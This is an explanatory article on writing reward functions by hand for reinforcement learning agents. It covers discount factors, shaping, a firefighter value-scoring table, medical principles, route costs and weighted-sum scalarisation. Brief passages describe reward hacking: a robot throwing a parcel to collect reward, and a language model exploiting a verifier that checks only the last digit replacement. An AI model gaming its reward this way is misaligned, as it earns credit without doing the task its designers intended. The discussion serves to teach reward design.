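# Writing Reward Functions by Hand for Sequential Decision-Making Agents

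## What a reward function is and what an agent does with it

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to an action taken in a particular situation. Engineers write reward functions for reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts, receives a number, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that yields a higher total. The agent may steer a simulated car, move the joints of a walking robot, play a strategy game or, as a language model with access to tools, edit files and book travel. Researchers call these tasks sequential decision-making because the agent acts many times in a row and an early action changes what it can do later.

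Designers can fit a reward function to people's judgements of good and bad behaviour, or they can write one by hand, for example by adding points for reaching the destination and subtracting points for a collision. Some hand-written reward functions have only four or five terms, and anyone who can read a formula can argue about them. They are still hard to write well, because they include only what the designers have expressed as numbers.

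### One parcel, two routes

Researchers usually model a sequential decision-making task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, give the usual definition in five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The reward is restricted in the same way. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, let it depend on the state alone, on the state and action, or on the state, action and next state.

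An imaginary robot carries a parcel from the front door of an office to a desk upstairs. The task has five states: door, lobby, ramp, landing and desk. At the door, the robot can wait, enter the lobby or climb the ramp. Both routes meet at the landing, one step from the desk, where the run ends. The designer gives a reward of 0 for waiting, −1 for entering the lobby and −8 for pushing through the crowd there to the landing. Climbing the ramp drains the battery and gets −3, and going on from the ramp to the landing gets −1. The last step, from the landing to the desk, delivers the parcel and gets +10.

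A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, for instance "at the door, take the ramp". A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The return adds up the rewards along a trajectory, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each later reward a little more than the one before it:

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

With γ = 1, later rewards do not shrink, so the lobby route totals −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 and the ramp route totals −3 − 1 + 10 = 6. With γ = 0.9, the lobby route totals −1 + 0.9 × (−8) + 0.81 × 10 = −0.1 and the ramp route totals −3 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 4.2.

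| Route | First step | Second step | Third step | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | −1 | −8 | +10 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Ramp | −3 | −1 | +10 | 6 | 4.2 |

An agent that compared only the rewards for its first action would wait at the door, since 0 beats both −1 and −3, and the parcel would never arrive. If waiting were not an option, the agent would choose the lobby, since −1 beats −3, and meet the crowd one step later. Comparing whole trajectories avoids both mistakes, because waiting forever returns 0, the lobby route returns at most 1, and the ramp route returns more than either. The discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count. If γ is below 0.6, both routes return less than zero and waiting becomes the best choice, even though the rewards are unchanged. The designer is therefore specifying part of the task when choosing γ, and a careless choice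 can change which behaviour is best.

Most tasks also involve chance. Suppose the lobby is empty one morning in four, that the penalty for crossing it is then only −1, and that the robot cannot see the crowd from the door. Without discounting, the lobby route returns 8 on an empty morning and 1 on the others, an average of 2.75. This average is called the expected return. The ramp always returns 6, so it is still the better route. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

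Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, recommends considering a reward function separately from learning. Together with the discount factor, the reward function ranks every possible policy by expected return. Editing it may change that order. For example, reducing the crowd penalty from −8 to −2 raises the lobby route's return to 7 and puts it ahead of the ramp, while multiplying every reward by a hundred leaves the order unchanged. Knox compares return in reinforcement learning to utility in utility theory, fitness in evolutionary algorithms, and cost with the sign reversed in control theory.

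Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions a set of preferences must meet for this to be true, and some goals do not meet them.

### Three things designers call "reward"

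In conversation and in many papers, "reward" refers to a performance measure, a training signal or a set of hints. It is useful to distinguish these meanings.

The designer judges the finished agent by a performance measure. For the parcel robot, this might be the share of parcels that reach the right desk undamaged within ten minutes. The agent may never receive this number. It trains on the reward function, which can be the same as the performance measure or only a proxy for it. Abel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice first decides what the task is, then looks for a reward function that will lead Bob to do it. She can know what task she wants done and still fail to find such a reward function.

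NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, shows how much a reward can differ from the goal it stands in for. Winning the game, which is called Ascension, comes a very long way from the start, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes a failure of such agents to the score being an imperfect substitute for progress towards Ascension.

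Hints are extra rewards that speed up learning but do not state the goal. Adding them is called shaping, and Abel and colleagues call the hints "bread crumbs". Some robotics benchmarks supply one reward function with hints and one without. *RDA* (2026), which tests automatic reward design, compares its results with both. The reward function without hints gives 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so it matches the performance measure exactly. The benchmark developers write the one with hints by hand, typically adding credit for getting closer to the target.

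More often, designers put everything into one sum. *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2026) rewards a racing car for speed and progress and penalises it for collisions and stalling. It also penalises the car when its lookahead distance (how far along the track the steering aims) strays from a hand-made estimate of the ideal. The paper describes this last term as only a shaping signal, but the agent receives a single total at each step, which does not distinguish the goal from the advice. If following the estimate yields more reward than driving fast, training will favour following the estimate.

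### Paying for results or for methods

Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, hold that designers should use the reward to specify what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. Knox notes that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give nearly the same advice in their widely used AI textbook. Sutton and Barto add that knowledge about good methods belongs elsewhere, for example in the agent's initial policy. In chess, this means rewarding the agent for winning but not for capturing pieces, since an agent rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces and lose the game.

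The advice can work even when the result comes late. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game that trained only on wins and losses. It reached superhuman play even though its practice games averaged about 730 turns.

Practice often departs from the advice. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found that 13 included shaping, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane. Robotics departs from it further. The walking controller in *FORGE* (2026) trains on four groups of terms, and only the task group concerns following the commanded speed and turn. The others cover when each foot should touch the ground, where the feet and hands should travel (with a reference path for the hands), and general restraint in movement.

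Reward terms that go beyond the command can be justified. A robot that reaches the right speed by thrashing its joints has followed the command but may soon break. *Shape Your Body* (2026) uses a reward with 23 terms: two for matching the commanded movement, two for staying "alive", and 19 penalties on things like joint torque, tilting and collisions between the robot's own parts. A torque penalty reflects real harm if the motors overheat, and is a hint about style if they do not. The formula is the same in both cases, so the designer has to know which applies.

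### Words for what goes wrong

Misspecification is a difference between what the reward function ranks highest and what the designer wants. The parcel robot's reward function, for example, gives +10 when the parcel reaches the desk, whether or not it arrives intact. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward by exploiting a misspecification, as when the robot learns to throw the parcel up from the landing, which earns the +10 but breaks the vase inside. A degenerate solution is a policy that scores well by avoiding the task. For example, the robot waits at the door forever because the reward function penalises moving but not waiting.

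A small change can produce that last case. If the ramp is closed for repairs and γ stays at 0.9, the lobby route returns −0.1 and waiting returns 0. The optimal policy is then to stand at the door with the parcel, even though the designer wrote no reward for standing still. With γ = 1, the same robot would deliver the parcel for a return of 1.

A misspecified reward function can go a long time without doing harm if no agent comes across the behaviour that exploits it. Some misspecification is probably normal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a designer's true preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so in practice the agent always optimises a proxy.

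*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a language model has to replace every digit in a string according to a table, but the reward program checks only the last replacement. An answer with only the last replacement right receives the same reward as a fully correct one, so the reward gives the model no incentive to get the others right.

Written rules can also be too strict. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) trains language-model agents against explicit rules for tasks in banking, travel and office work, and notes that such a reward is "exact with respect to its predicates, not to the author's intent". In 26 of the 71 training runs that completed their task but broke a rule, the rule had blocked a legitimate action.

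### Where designers still write rewards by hand, and why

Hand-written rewards are still common in 2026. In robotics they tend to be long lists of weighted terms. *HLO-AMP* (2026), on humanoid robots that walk and handle objects, uses eleven terms, including a bonus of 5 for every step the robot keeps going. The bonus discourages the robot from learning to end the run early to escape further penalties.

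Driving papers tend to use shorter formulas. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds four terms: distance covered along the lane, speed, a deduction for drifting from the lane's centre, and a bonus or penalty when the run ends. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies instead, reducing the reward for progress when the car drives uncomfortably or comes too close to a collision. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, 2026), the penalty for hitting another vehicle grows with speed, so a crash at 20 metres per second is penalised three times as heavily as one at a standstill. Each simulated car also gets its own randomly drawn weight for collisions, so some drive more cautiously than others.

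For language models, the hand-written part is usually a check. A program runs tests on code, or compares a mathematical answer with the known one, and returns a score. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 whose reward had just two parts, one for the format of the response and one for the answer. It also reports that an early version of the original model, trained on rules alone, began to mix languages in its output, since no rule required a single language. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that passing the available tests is necessary for correct code but not sufficient.

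One reason to write a reward by hand rather than learn it from people is that a written rule can be inspected. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* criticises training on human preference data for low transparency, low controllability and high cost, because the values are only implicit in thousands of comparisons between outputs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, adds that a program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and lets the engineer work out in advance what behaviour it will encourage. It also argues that flattery can raise the score from a learned scorer but not from a program that checks whether tests pass. That is true, but the digit experiment shows that a model can exploit a gap in a program just as well.

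Weighted sums are also useful because the designer can raise the collision penalty and leave everything else alone. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) list ease of interpretation among the advantages of such sums. But they also say that reward design is still largely done by experts, and that even experts often work by trial and error.

Hand-written checks also work only for qualities that a rule can test. *What Broke & Why* concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be tested this way, and leaves it to learned rewards. Some teams use both. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how an agent's surroundings will respond, with 90% of the reward's weight on a language model's rubric score and 10% on hand-written rules. It credits the rules with limiting reward hacking.

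Sometimes, though, there is little data from which to learn a reward function. In *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training*, Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir (2025) wanted to score decisions at a fire against values such as professionalism and teamwork. Learning a reward would have required records of how firefighters behave, which are scarce or difficult to collect. They judged it more reasonable to ask experts and write down how far each action promotes or undermines each value, on a scale from −1 to +1.

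## Turning a named value into scores for actions

A fire brigade can list "professionalism" in its code of ethics without deciding whether a firefighter who enters a burning flat before checking the equipment has acted professionally. Someone writing a reward function has to decide, and has to express the decision as a number. Osman and colleagues turn the named value into a number in three steps.

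First, people who know the work identify the value and agree on what it means in practice. Official documents usually name the value but leave much of its meaning open. Professionalism, for example, may include keeping calm, communicating well and continuing to learn, as well as following standard procedures. Next, the designers translate the value into behaviour that an observer could record in a simulation. For teamwork, this might be radioing news of a victim within a set time, standing where one can cover a colleague entering a room, or answering a call for help quickly enough. Finally, they write a rule that scores each action in each kind of state from −1 to +1. A score of +1 means the action fully serves the value, −1 means it goes directly against it, and 0 means it makes no difference. Fractions express partial agreement or conflict.

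Such a rule is an alignment function, and each value *V* has its own:

*A*_V(state, action) ∈ [−1, +1]

An alignment function is therefore a reward function for one value. Osman and colleagues use it to show trainees how each decision they made in the simulation scored, and to let an algorithm search the same simulation for the policies that score best.

### A fire in a block of flats

Their worked case is a fire in a multi-storey residential building in a crowded neighbourhood. The fire is spreading beyond the flat where it began, there is no reliable floor plan, and nobody knows how many people are trapped. The simulation reduces all this to five variables:

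- fire intensity: none, low, moderate, high or severe
- occupants still inside: 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4
- equipment: ready or not ready
- knowledge of the situation, which often depends on visibility: good or poor
- the firefighter's health: perfect, slightly injured, moderately injured or incapacitated

That makes 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 400 states. By default, a run starts with a moderate fire, four occupants, equipment not ready, poor knowledge and perfect health. It ends in success when everyone is out and the fire is extinguished, and in failure when the firefighter is incapacitated. These endings account for 112 of the states. In each of the other 288, the firefighter chooses from the same five actions.

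| Action | Intended effect | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants | One person fewer inside | Health drops one level if knowledge is poor or the equipment is not ready, and one more level if the fire is moderate or worse. A severe fire also leaves the equipment not ready. |
| Contain fire | Fire drops one level | None |
| Aggressive fire suppression | Fire drops two levels | Same as for evacuating |
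| Prepare equipment | Equipment becomes ready | None |
| Update knowledge | Knowledge becomes good | None |

Osman and colleagues describe a fire whose intensity changes by chance, but their rules for the five actions can only lower it. No action restores health, and waiting does not harm the occupants. Delay makes nothing physically worse under these rules, so any reason to hurry has to come from the scores.

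### The score table

Members of the Catalan Fire Brigade helped choose two values, professionalism and proximity, that often conflict in real operations. Professionalism means following the organisation's formal rules and procedures, which in this brigade put firefighter safety ahead of aggressive or risky tactics. Proximity means understanding the society and territory in which the incident happens, and responding quickly when lives or livelihoods are at stake. It can justify a rescue under poor conditions if someone might die while firefighters wait. A firefighter who enters without preparation may therefore violate protocol but still serve proximity, if that is the only chance of saving someone.

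The complete scores are as follows.

| Action | Situation | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants | Someone is inside | From +1 (no fire, good knowledge) down to 0 (severe fire, poor knowledge) | +1 |
| Evacuate occupants | Nobody is inside | −1 | −1 |
| Contain fire | Fire is burning | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Contain fire | No fire | −1 | −1 |
| Aggressive fire suppression | Fire is burning, equipment ready | +0.6 | +0.5 |
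| Aggressive fire suppression | Fire is burning, equipment not ready | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Aggressive fire suppression | No fire | −1 | −1 |
| Prepare equipment | Equipment not ready | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Prepare equipment | Equipment already ready | −1 | −1 |
| Update knowledge | Knowledge poor | +1 | −0.5 |
| Update knowledge | Knowledge already good | −1 | −1 |

These eleven rows score 1,440 combinations of state and action, and Osman and colleagues give a reason for each row. Evacuating people is fully professional when conditions are safe and becomes less so as the danger rises. It always scores +1 for proximity because it serves that value most directly. Containing the fire gets +0.8 for professionalism because it is a controlled response, but only +0.2 for proximity because it makes the building safer without rescuing anyone. Aggressive suppression is riskier, so its professionalism score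 is lower and halves when the equipment isn't ready. It gets +0.5 for proximity because it brings the fire under control fast.

Preparing equipment is moderately professional, but counts slightly against proximity because it delays the rescue. Updating knowledge means clearing smoke, getting a better floor plan or obtaining new intelligence. It gets the full +1 for professionalism because it leads to informed decisions that follow protocol, and −0.5 for proximity because it also delays the rescue. The remaining rows all cover pointless actions, such as fighting a fire that is already out. These get −1 on both values because they waste time and resources.

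Several of these scores are open to argument. Proximity is introduced as an understanding of the local community, but the simulation has no variables describing that community, such as whether the residents are elderly, what languages they speak or which businesses share the building. The proximity scores measure urgency instead. The one action that improves the firefighter's understanding of the situation even loses half a point on proximity.

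The professionalism scores are also odd. Even the most reckless rescue scores at least 0, while preparing equipment that is already prepared scores −1. A firefighter who double-checks an air tank therefore scores lower than one who goes into a severe fire blind to attempt a rescue. Readiness also affects the score for aggressive suppression but not the score for evacuation, although Osman and colleagues' example of professionalism is preparing equipment before entering a hazardous zone.

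The evacuation row leaves the values between +1 and 0 open. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, fill them in for a nearly identical fire with the formula

professionalism = max(0, 1 − 0.2*f* − 0.1*v*)

where *f* is the fire intensity and *v* stands for visibility. They intend the score to fall as the fire grows and as visibility gets worse, so *v* ought to be 1 when visibility is poor and 0 when it is good. But in their worked example, evacuating with no fire and good visibility scores 0.9. That is only possible if good visibility counts as 1, in which case seeing clearly makes the rescue *less* professional. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the scenario for their own experiments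 and reproduced the reversal: their table subtracts 0.1 for knowledge and codes good knowledge as 1. A tenth of a point is not much. Still, the formula contradicts the sentence that explains it, and a second team copied it into their specification.

### Scoring the act or its outcome

Osman and colleagues' alignment functions score whether an action meets the organisation's expectations in the context in which the firefighter takes it. Their main design choice is to exclude the action's outcomes from the score.

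For example, suppose that in the start state the firefighter goes straight in and evacuates someone. The firefighter loses one level of health because the equipment isn't ready and knowledge is poor, and another from the moderate fire. The firefighter is now moderately injured, and three people remain inside. A second evacuation incapacitates the firefighter and ends the run with two people still in the building. It gets +1 for proximity and a positive score for professionalism, as the first did.

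The version in *Bridging the Gap* adds an exception. If an action leaves the firefighter incapacitated, it scores −1 under both values, whatever the table would otherwise award, because the firefighter can no longer rescue anyone or put out the fire. The injury rules in that version are also milder. An evacuation lowers the firefighter's health by one level, and only when poor visibility, unready equipment and a moderate or worse fire coincide. From the same start, the firefighter can complete two evacuations for the usual scores, and the third scores −1. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep the exception for incapacitation.

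There are still good reasons to score the act. This brigade understands professionalism as following procedure, so a firefighter who followed procedure and lost a victim to a collapsing staircase did not act unprofessionally. An act score also comes with an explanation. Osman and colleagues imagine telling a trainee that entering at once showed commitment to the victims but put firefighter safety at risk because the team had not confirmed that it was ready. This is more useful to the trainee next time than hearing only that the run ended badly, particularly if bad luck played a part.

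Outcome scores spare the designer from judging every method in advance. If a firefighter finds an unexpected way to get people out, an outcome score still counts the people rescued, whereas a table of scores for acts has no entry for the new method. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues met a mild form of this problem when they added floors to the building, which brought the simulation to 1,200 states and seven actions. Going upstairs and going downstairs needed scores, and both got 0 by default, even though a brigade that values proximity would distinguish climbing towards a trapped family from walking away from one. Outcome scoring also follows the textbook advice to reward results and leave the method to the agent.

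Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that most proposals for agents that reason about values are consequentialist, meaning that they judge an action by whether it produces a good outcome. In *Measuring Value Alignment*, for example, Barez and Torr (2023) give each change of state a number from −1 to 1 for how much better or worse the new state is under a given value, then average those numbers to compare rules of behaviour. They illustrate this with an imaginary car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. Under the rule "always drive slowly", the car stays safe and the rule scores 0 for safety. Under the rule "drive fast when safe", moving from safe to unsafe counts −0.2 and moving from unsafe to an accident counts −0.4, and the average over the possible paths is about −0.22. The comparison correctly favours driving slowly. However, because the method scores only changes, it does not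 reward keeping a good state good, and the slow driver gets the same score that elsewhere stands for indifference. Barez and Torr add that nobody has yet tested the method empirically.

In mathematical terms the two approaches are closer than they look. *Bridging the Gap* defines an alignment function in its most general form over the state, the action and the next state, so that one function can score the act, the result or both. If the designer knows how likely each next state *s*′ is, the outcome scores average out to a score for the action *a* in state *s*:

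*R*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

Suppose an evacuation is worth +1 if the firefighter comes out able to continue and −1 if not, and the risk of incapacitation is one in ten. The act is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and an agent that maximises expected return will choose the same policies whether the designer scores the act or its outcomes. When each action has only one possible result, no averaging is needed, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that their scores could omit the next state for this reason. In practice, scoring acts requires the designer to estimate the consequences beforehand and build them into the table, while scoring outcomes lets the simulation work them out during the run.

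Scoring acts does not make an agent follow duties. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, finds it less obvious how reinforcement learning could align an agent with moral frameworks that are not consequentialist. The firefighter table can give an act a score of −0.5, but the agent adds up its rewards, so it will still choose the act whenever later rewards outweigh the penalty. A person who believes that some acts are simply wrong does not weigh them against later benefits in this way.

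### Four principles of medicine

Doctors have values of both kinds. In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues tried to write formulas for the four principles of bioethics that Beauchamp and Childress made standard: beneficence (do the patient good), non-maleficence (avoid harm), autonomy (respect the patient's choices) and justice (treat people fairly).

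They score beneficence and non-maleficence purely by outcome. A list of criteria describes the patient before and after treatment, including frailty, discomfort, expected survival and the ability to manage daily life. The formula compares the two descriptions and ignores which treatment the doctor gave. In the simplest version it adds up the changes:

score = Σ (*c*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ′)

Here *c*ᵢ is a criterion's value before the treatment and *c*ᵢ′ is its value afterwards. If high discomfort counts as 3 and low discomfort as 1, a treatment that lowers discomfort from high to low adds 2. The subtraction assumes that lower numbers are better, which is true for discomfort but not for independence in daily life, so the designer has to reverse some scales. The designer also has to bring all the scales to comparable sizes before adding.

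Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue that medical actions must be scored by their outcomes because the same treatment can have different results. That uncertainty could equally support the opposite conclusion, that a doctor should not lose points for a complication nobody could have predicted. Which conclusion is right depends on what the score is for. Luck averages out for an agent that trains over thousands of simulated patients, but not for a doctor or a trainee firefighter whose single case is under review.

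Autonomy works differently. Its score depends on whether the doctor kept three moral norms, whatever happened to the patient afterwards. The patient must know what accepting or refusing the treatment would mean, unless they prefer not to know. The doctor must respect the patient's wishes. And nobody may coerce or persuade the patient either way. The medical team marks each norm *n* as kept (1) or broken (0), since judging this takes consent forms and conversations that a program cannot easily assess. One suggested formula is a weighted sum:

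autonomy = Σ *w*ₙ · sat(*a*, *n*)

where *w*ₙ is the weight of a norm and sat(*a*, *n*) is the 1 or 0 for the treatment *a*.

This sum fits poorly with the principle it is meant to express. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say that disregarding a patient's directives is never acceptable. With equal weights of one third, however, a surgeon who fully informs a patient, puts no pressure on them and then operates despite their refusal still scores two thirds. Taking the lowest of the three marks instead of their sum would give a score of 0 whenever the surgeon broke any norm.

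They have no formula for justice. Whether a treatment is just depends partly on what similar patients received, and a description of one patient does not include that.

### Scoring by measured features

Sometimes a quantity already exists that rises and falls with the value, and the designer can use it directly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do this in Roadworld, a simulation of drivers choosing routes through part of the Shanghai road network. Its states are 714 road segments, and an action is the choice of the next segment at a junction. Three values matter to the drivers, and each is a cost with a minus sign in front:

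- sustainability = −(fuel used on the segment)
- comfort = −(discomfort cost of the segment)
- efficiency = −(travel time on the segment)

Each cost is the length of the segment multiplied by a fixed number for its type of road.

| Road type | Fuel | Discomfort | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 12 | 30 | 14.29 |
| Secondary | 9 | 15 | 50 |
| Tertiary | 7 | 8 | 50 |
| Unclassified | 20 | 1 | 25 |
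| Residential | 20 | 1 | 66.67 |
| Living street | 25 | 1 | 66.67 |

For the same distance, a primary road uses less fuel and takes about a fifth of the time of a residential street, but causes thirty times the discomfort. To put the three costs on similar scales, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide each by its total along the most costly path. The upper limit of the score is 0 rather than +1, and every metre driven lowers the total.

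Eighteen numbers are enough to score the whole road network on three values, and adding a street requires only its type and length. No panel of experts has to discuss how sustainable a left turn is. Someone could also measure fuel and time on a real road, but no instrument could confirm that containing a fire scores +0.8 on professionalism.

These scores still depend on judgement. Measuring sustainability by fuel leaves out noise and the safety of children playing in a living street. Comfort is hardly a measurement. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues rate faster roads as less comfortable, but a driver who finds a wide main road relaxing and a narrow lane stressful would reverse the ranking. Even the time column is surprising, since unclassified roads, which are usually minor, take half as long per unit of length as secondary roads.

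Two measured features can also be correlated. Faster roads tend to use less fuel in this network, so the same segments often score well on both sustainability and efficiency, and a driver's route may not show which one the driver cares about. Osman and colleagues chose professionalism and proximity for the firefighter table because the two values conflict on several actions.

Features work well for values that mean using less of something. For professionalism, however, the closest measurable quantities would be things like minutes of preparation or the number of checks completed, and a firefighter can increase both without fighting the fire.

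### Agreeing on the numbers

Osman and colleagues consider agreement among stakeholders very hard to reach but essential, because training based on definitions that the brigade rejects would be neither legitimate nor effective. People interpret abstract values differently. Human behaviour is hard to codify, and a definition precise enough to score may be too rigid for the next emergency. Brigades also differ in their values. Many fire services in Ecuador traditionally honour self-sacrifice and encourage firefighters to push beyond their limits, while the Catalan brigade makes firefighter safety a core value. An Ecuadorian officer might therefore reasonably want the evacuation scores to rise with the danger.

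One remedy Osman and colleagues mention is to combine the stakeholders' views using methods from computational social choice, the study of procedures for turning many people's preferences into one decision. This would produce a single table, but perhaps not one that any of the stakeholders would have written.

For the medical project, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues spent several months in 2023 and 2024 in long discussions with three doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. The discussions produced the lists of criteria and norms, but defining the exact functions was slow, and the result would still have represented only three people's views. They therefore designed a questionnaire in which ten doctors and nurses would say whether a treatment promoted or demoted each principle for a set of invented patients. A program could then search for a formula that fit the answers. *Towards Automating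 the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that also learns clinicians' implicit definitions before it compares treatments.

The firefighter scores have not yet had a comparable trial. Osman and colleagues have implemented the whole framework and simulated the firefighter's actions, but at publication they had not tested it in real training. The model also contains only one firefighter, so it cannot score their examples of teamwork, which are making radio calls and providing cover for colleagues. The researchers plan to try the framework with the Catalan Fire Brigade and collect feedback from trainees and training officers, who can judge whether +0.8 is the right score for containing a fire.

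## Combining several values into one objective

In the firefighter simulation, preparing equipment scores +0.5 for professionalism and −0.1 for proximity. An agent that maximises one return cannot act on two separate numbers, so the designer has to decide how much of one value is worth giving up for the other. Researchers call this step scalarisation, and the usual way to do it is a weighted sum:

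*R* = *w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*R*ₙ

Each *R*ᵢ is the reward function for one value, and each *w*ᵢ is its weight. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so weights of 2 and 1 lead to the same choices as weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

Weighted sums are popular partly because standard learning algorithms can use them unchanged. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show that weighting the scores at every step and adding them up gives the same total as adding up each value's scores over the whole trajectory and then weighting the totals. The combined score is therefore an ordinary reward function.

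### A weight means nothing without units

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate the weighted sum with a driver choosing between two routes. The city route takes 1.8 units of time and uses 2.0 units of fuel, while the highway takes 2.1 units of time and uses 1.2 of fuel. The driver considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability, so time gets a weight of 2 and fuel a weight of 1. The city route scores 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway scores 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4, so the highway rates higher even though it is slower and the driver cares more about time.

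Now suppose someone measures fuel in a unit twice as large. The city route then uses 1.0 and the highway 0.6, the totals become −4.6 and −4.8, and the city route scores higher, even though the roads, the car and the weights haven't changed. The designer has to specify how much time is being compared with how much fuel before "twice as important" has a definite meaning.

In Roadworld, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide each cost by its highest total along any path, which cancels out the units. With a weight of 2 on time and 1 on fuel, the worst possible travel time is then twice as bad as the worst possible fuel use.

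If the two routes above are the only ones, the worst time is 2.1 and the worst fuel use is 2.0. The city route scores −2.71 and the highway −2.60, so the highway wins again. Now suppose the map gains a third road that takes 2.1 units of time and burns 6.0 units of fuel. No driver would choose this road, but it raises the worst fuel use to 6.0, which shrinks the fuel difference between the other two routes to a third of what it was. The city route now scores −2.05 and the highway −2.20, so adding the road has made the city route the best choice. The designer can avoid this by fixing the reference costs once and keeping them when the map changes.

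When every value has the same range, the designer still has to decide how much each one matters. The firefighter scores all lie between −1 and +1, but a point of professionalism is not necessarily worth as much as a point of proximity, so weighting them equally is a decision about what the brigade wants.

### Working back from a choice

A designer who finds it hard to name a weight may find it easier to choose between two outcomes. Suppose policy A earns 10 on the task and −2 on an ethical value, while policy B earns 7 and 0, and the designer is sure that B is better. With the task's weight fixed at 1 and the ethical weight at *w*, A scores 10 − 2*w* and B scores 7. B wins only if

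7 > 10 − 2*w*, or *w* > 1.5

Policy B scores 3 points lower on the task and 2 points higher on the ethical value, a loss of 1.5 task points for each ethical point gained. If the weight on the ethical value is exactly 1.5, the policies tie, and an agent could learn either.

One comparison sets only a lower limit on the weight. If the designer would not give up 5 task points to gain one ethical point, the weight must also be below 5. More comparisons narrow the range. Sometimes they contradict each other, which means that a judgement is mistaken, a score is wrong, or a weighted sum cannot represent what the designer wants. Knox and colleagues have used the same arithmetic in reverse to find out how much crash risk an agent would accept under published driving rewards.

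A weight that ranks two policies correctly may still lead to the wrong policy when there is a third. If a policy C earns 9 on the task and −0.5 on the ethical value, then with *w* = 2, A scores 6, B scores 7 and C scores 8. C stays ahead of B until the weight passes 4, because it earns 2 more task points than B and loses only half an ethical point. A designer who wants B has to find the policy that takes the largest weight to rank below B, and nobody can do that by inspection in a task with thousands of policies.

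### Computing a weight that guarantees the result

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give an algorithm for finding such a weight. In the problem they call ethical embedding, the designer wants the agent to do its own task as well as possible without giving up anything on a moral value.

One example is a small game about civility. An agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking the path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but may hit another agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. The task reward is +20 at the destination and −1 at every other step. The ethical reward is −1 for breaking the norm against hitting another agent and +1 for the praiseworthy act of using the bin. Actions that are slightly bad but permitted get 0, so that the reward does not restrict the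 agent more than the norms do.

The algorithm first keeps the task and ethical returns separate and computes the convex hull, which contains every policy that is optimal for at least one choice of positive weights. From the hull, it takes the two policies with the highest ethical returns. It then solves for the weight at which the one with the higher ethical return overtakes the other, as in the comparison of A and B.

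The civility game has three policies on its convex hull. The "regimented" policy obeys the norm against hitting people but does not always use the bin.

| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Total, *w* = 1 | Total, *w* = 6 | Total, *w* = 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.50 | 4.17 | 1.67 | 1.12 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0.12 | 1.55 | 2.15 | 2.282 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 2.03 | 2.294 |

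The ethical policy scores 1.43 − 0.59 = 0.84 lower on the task and 0.12 higher on the ethical value, so the weight on the ethical value has to exceed 0.84 / 0.12 = 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose 7.1 and train an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm. The agent's returns settle at those of the ethical policy within 1,500 practice runs. Their description of the training once gives the weight as 0.71, which would have made the unethical policy optimal.

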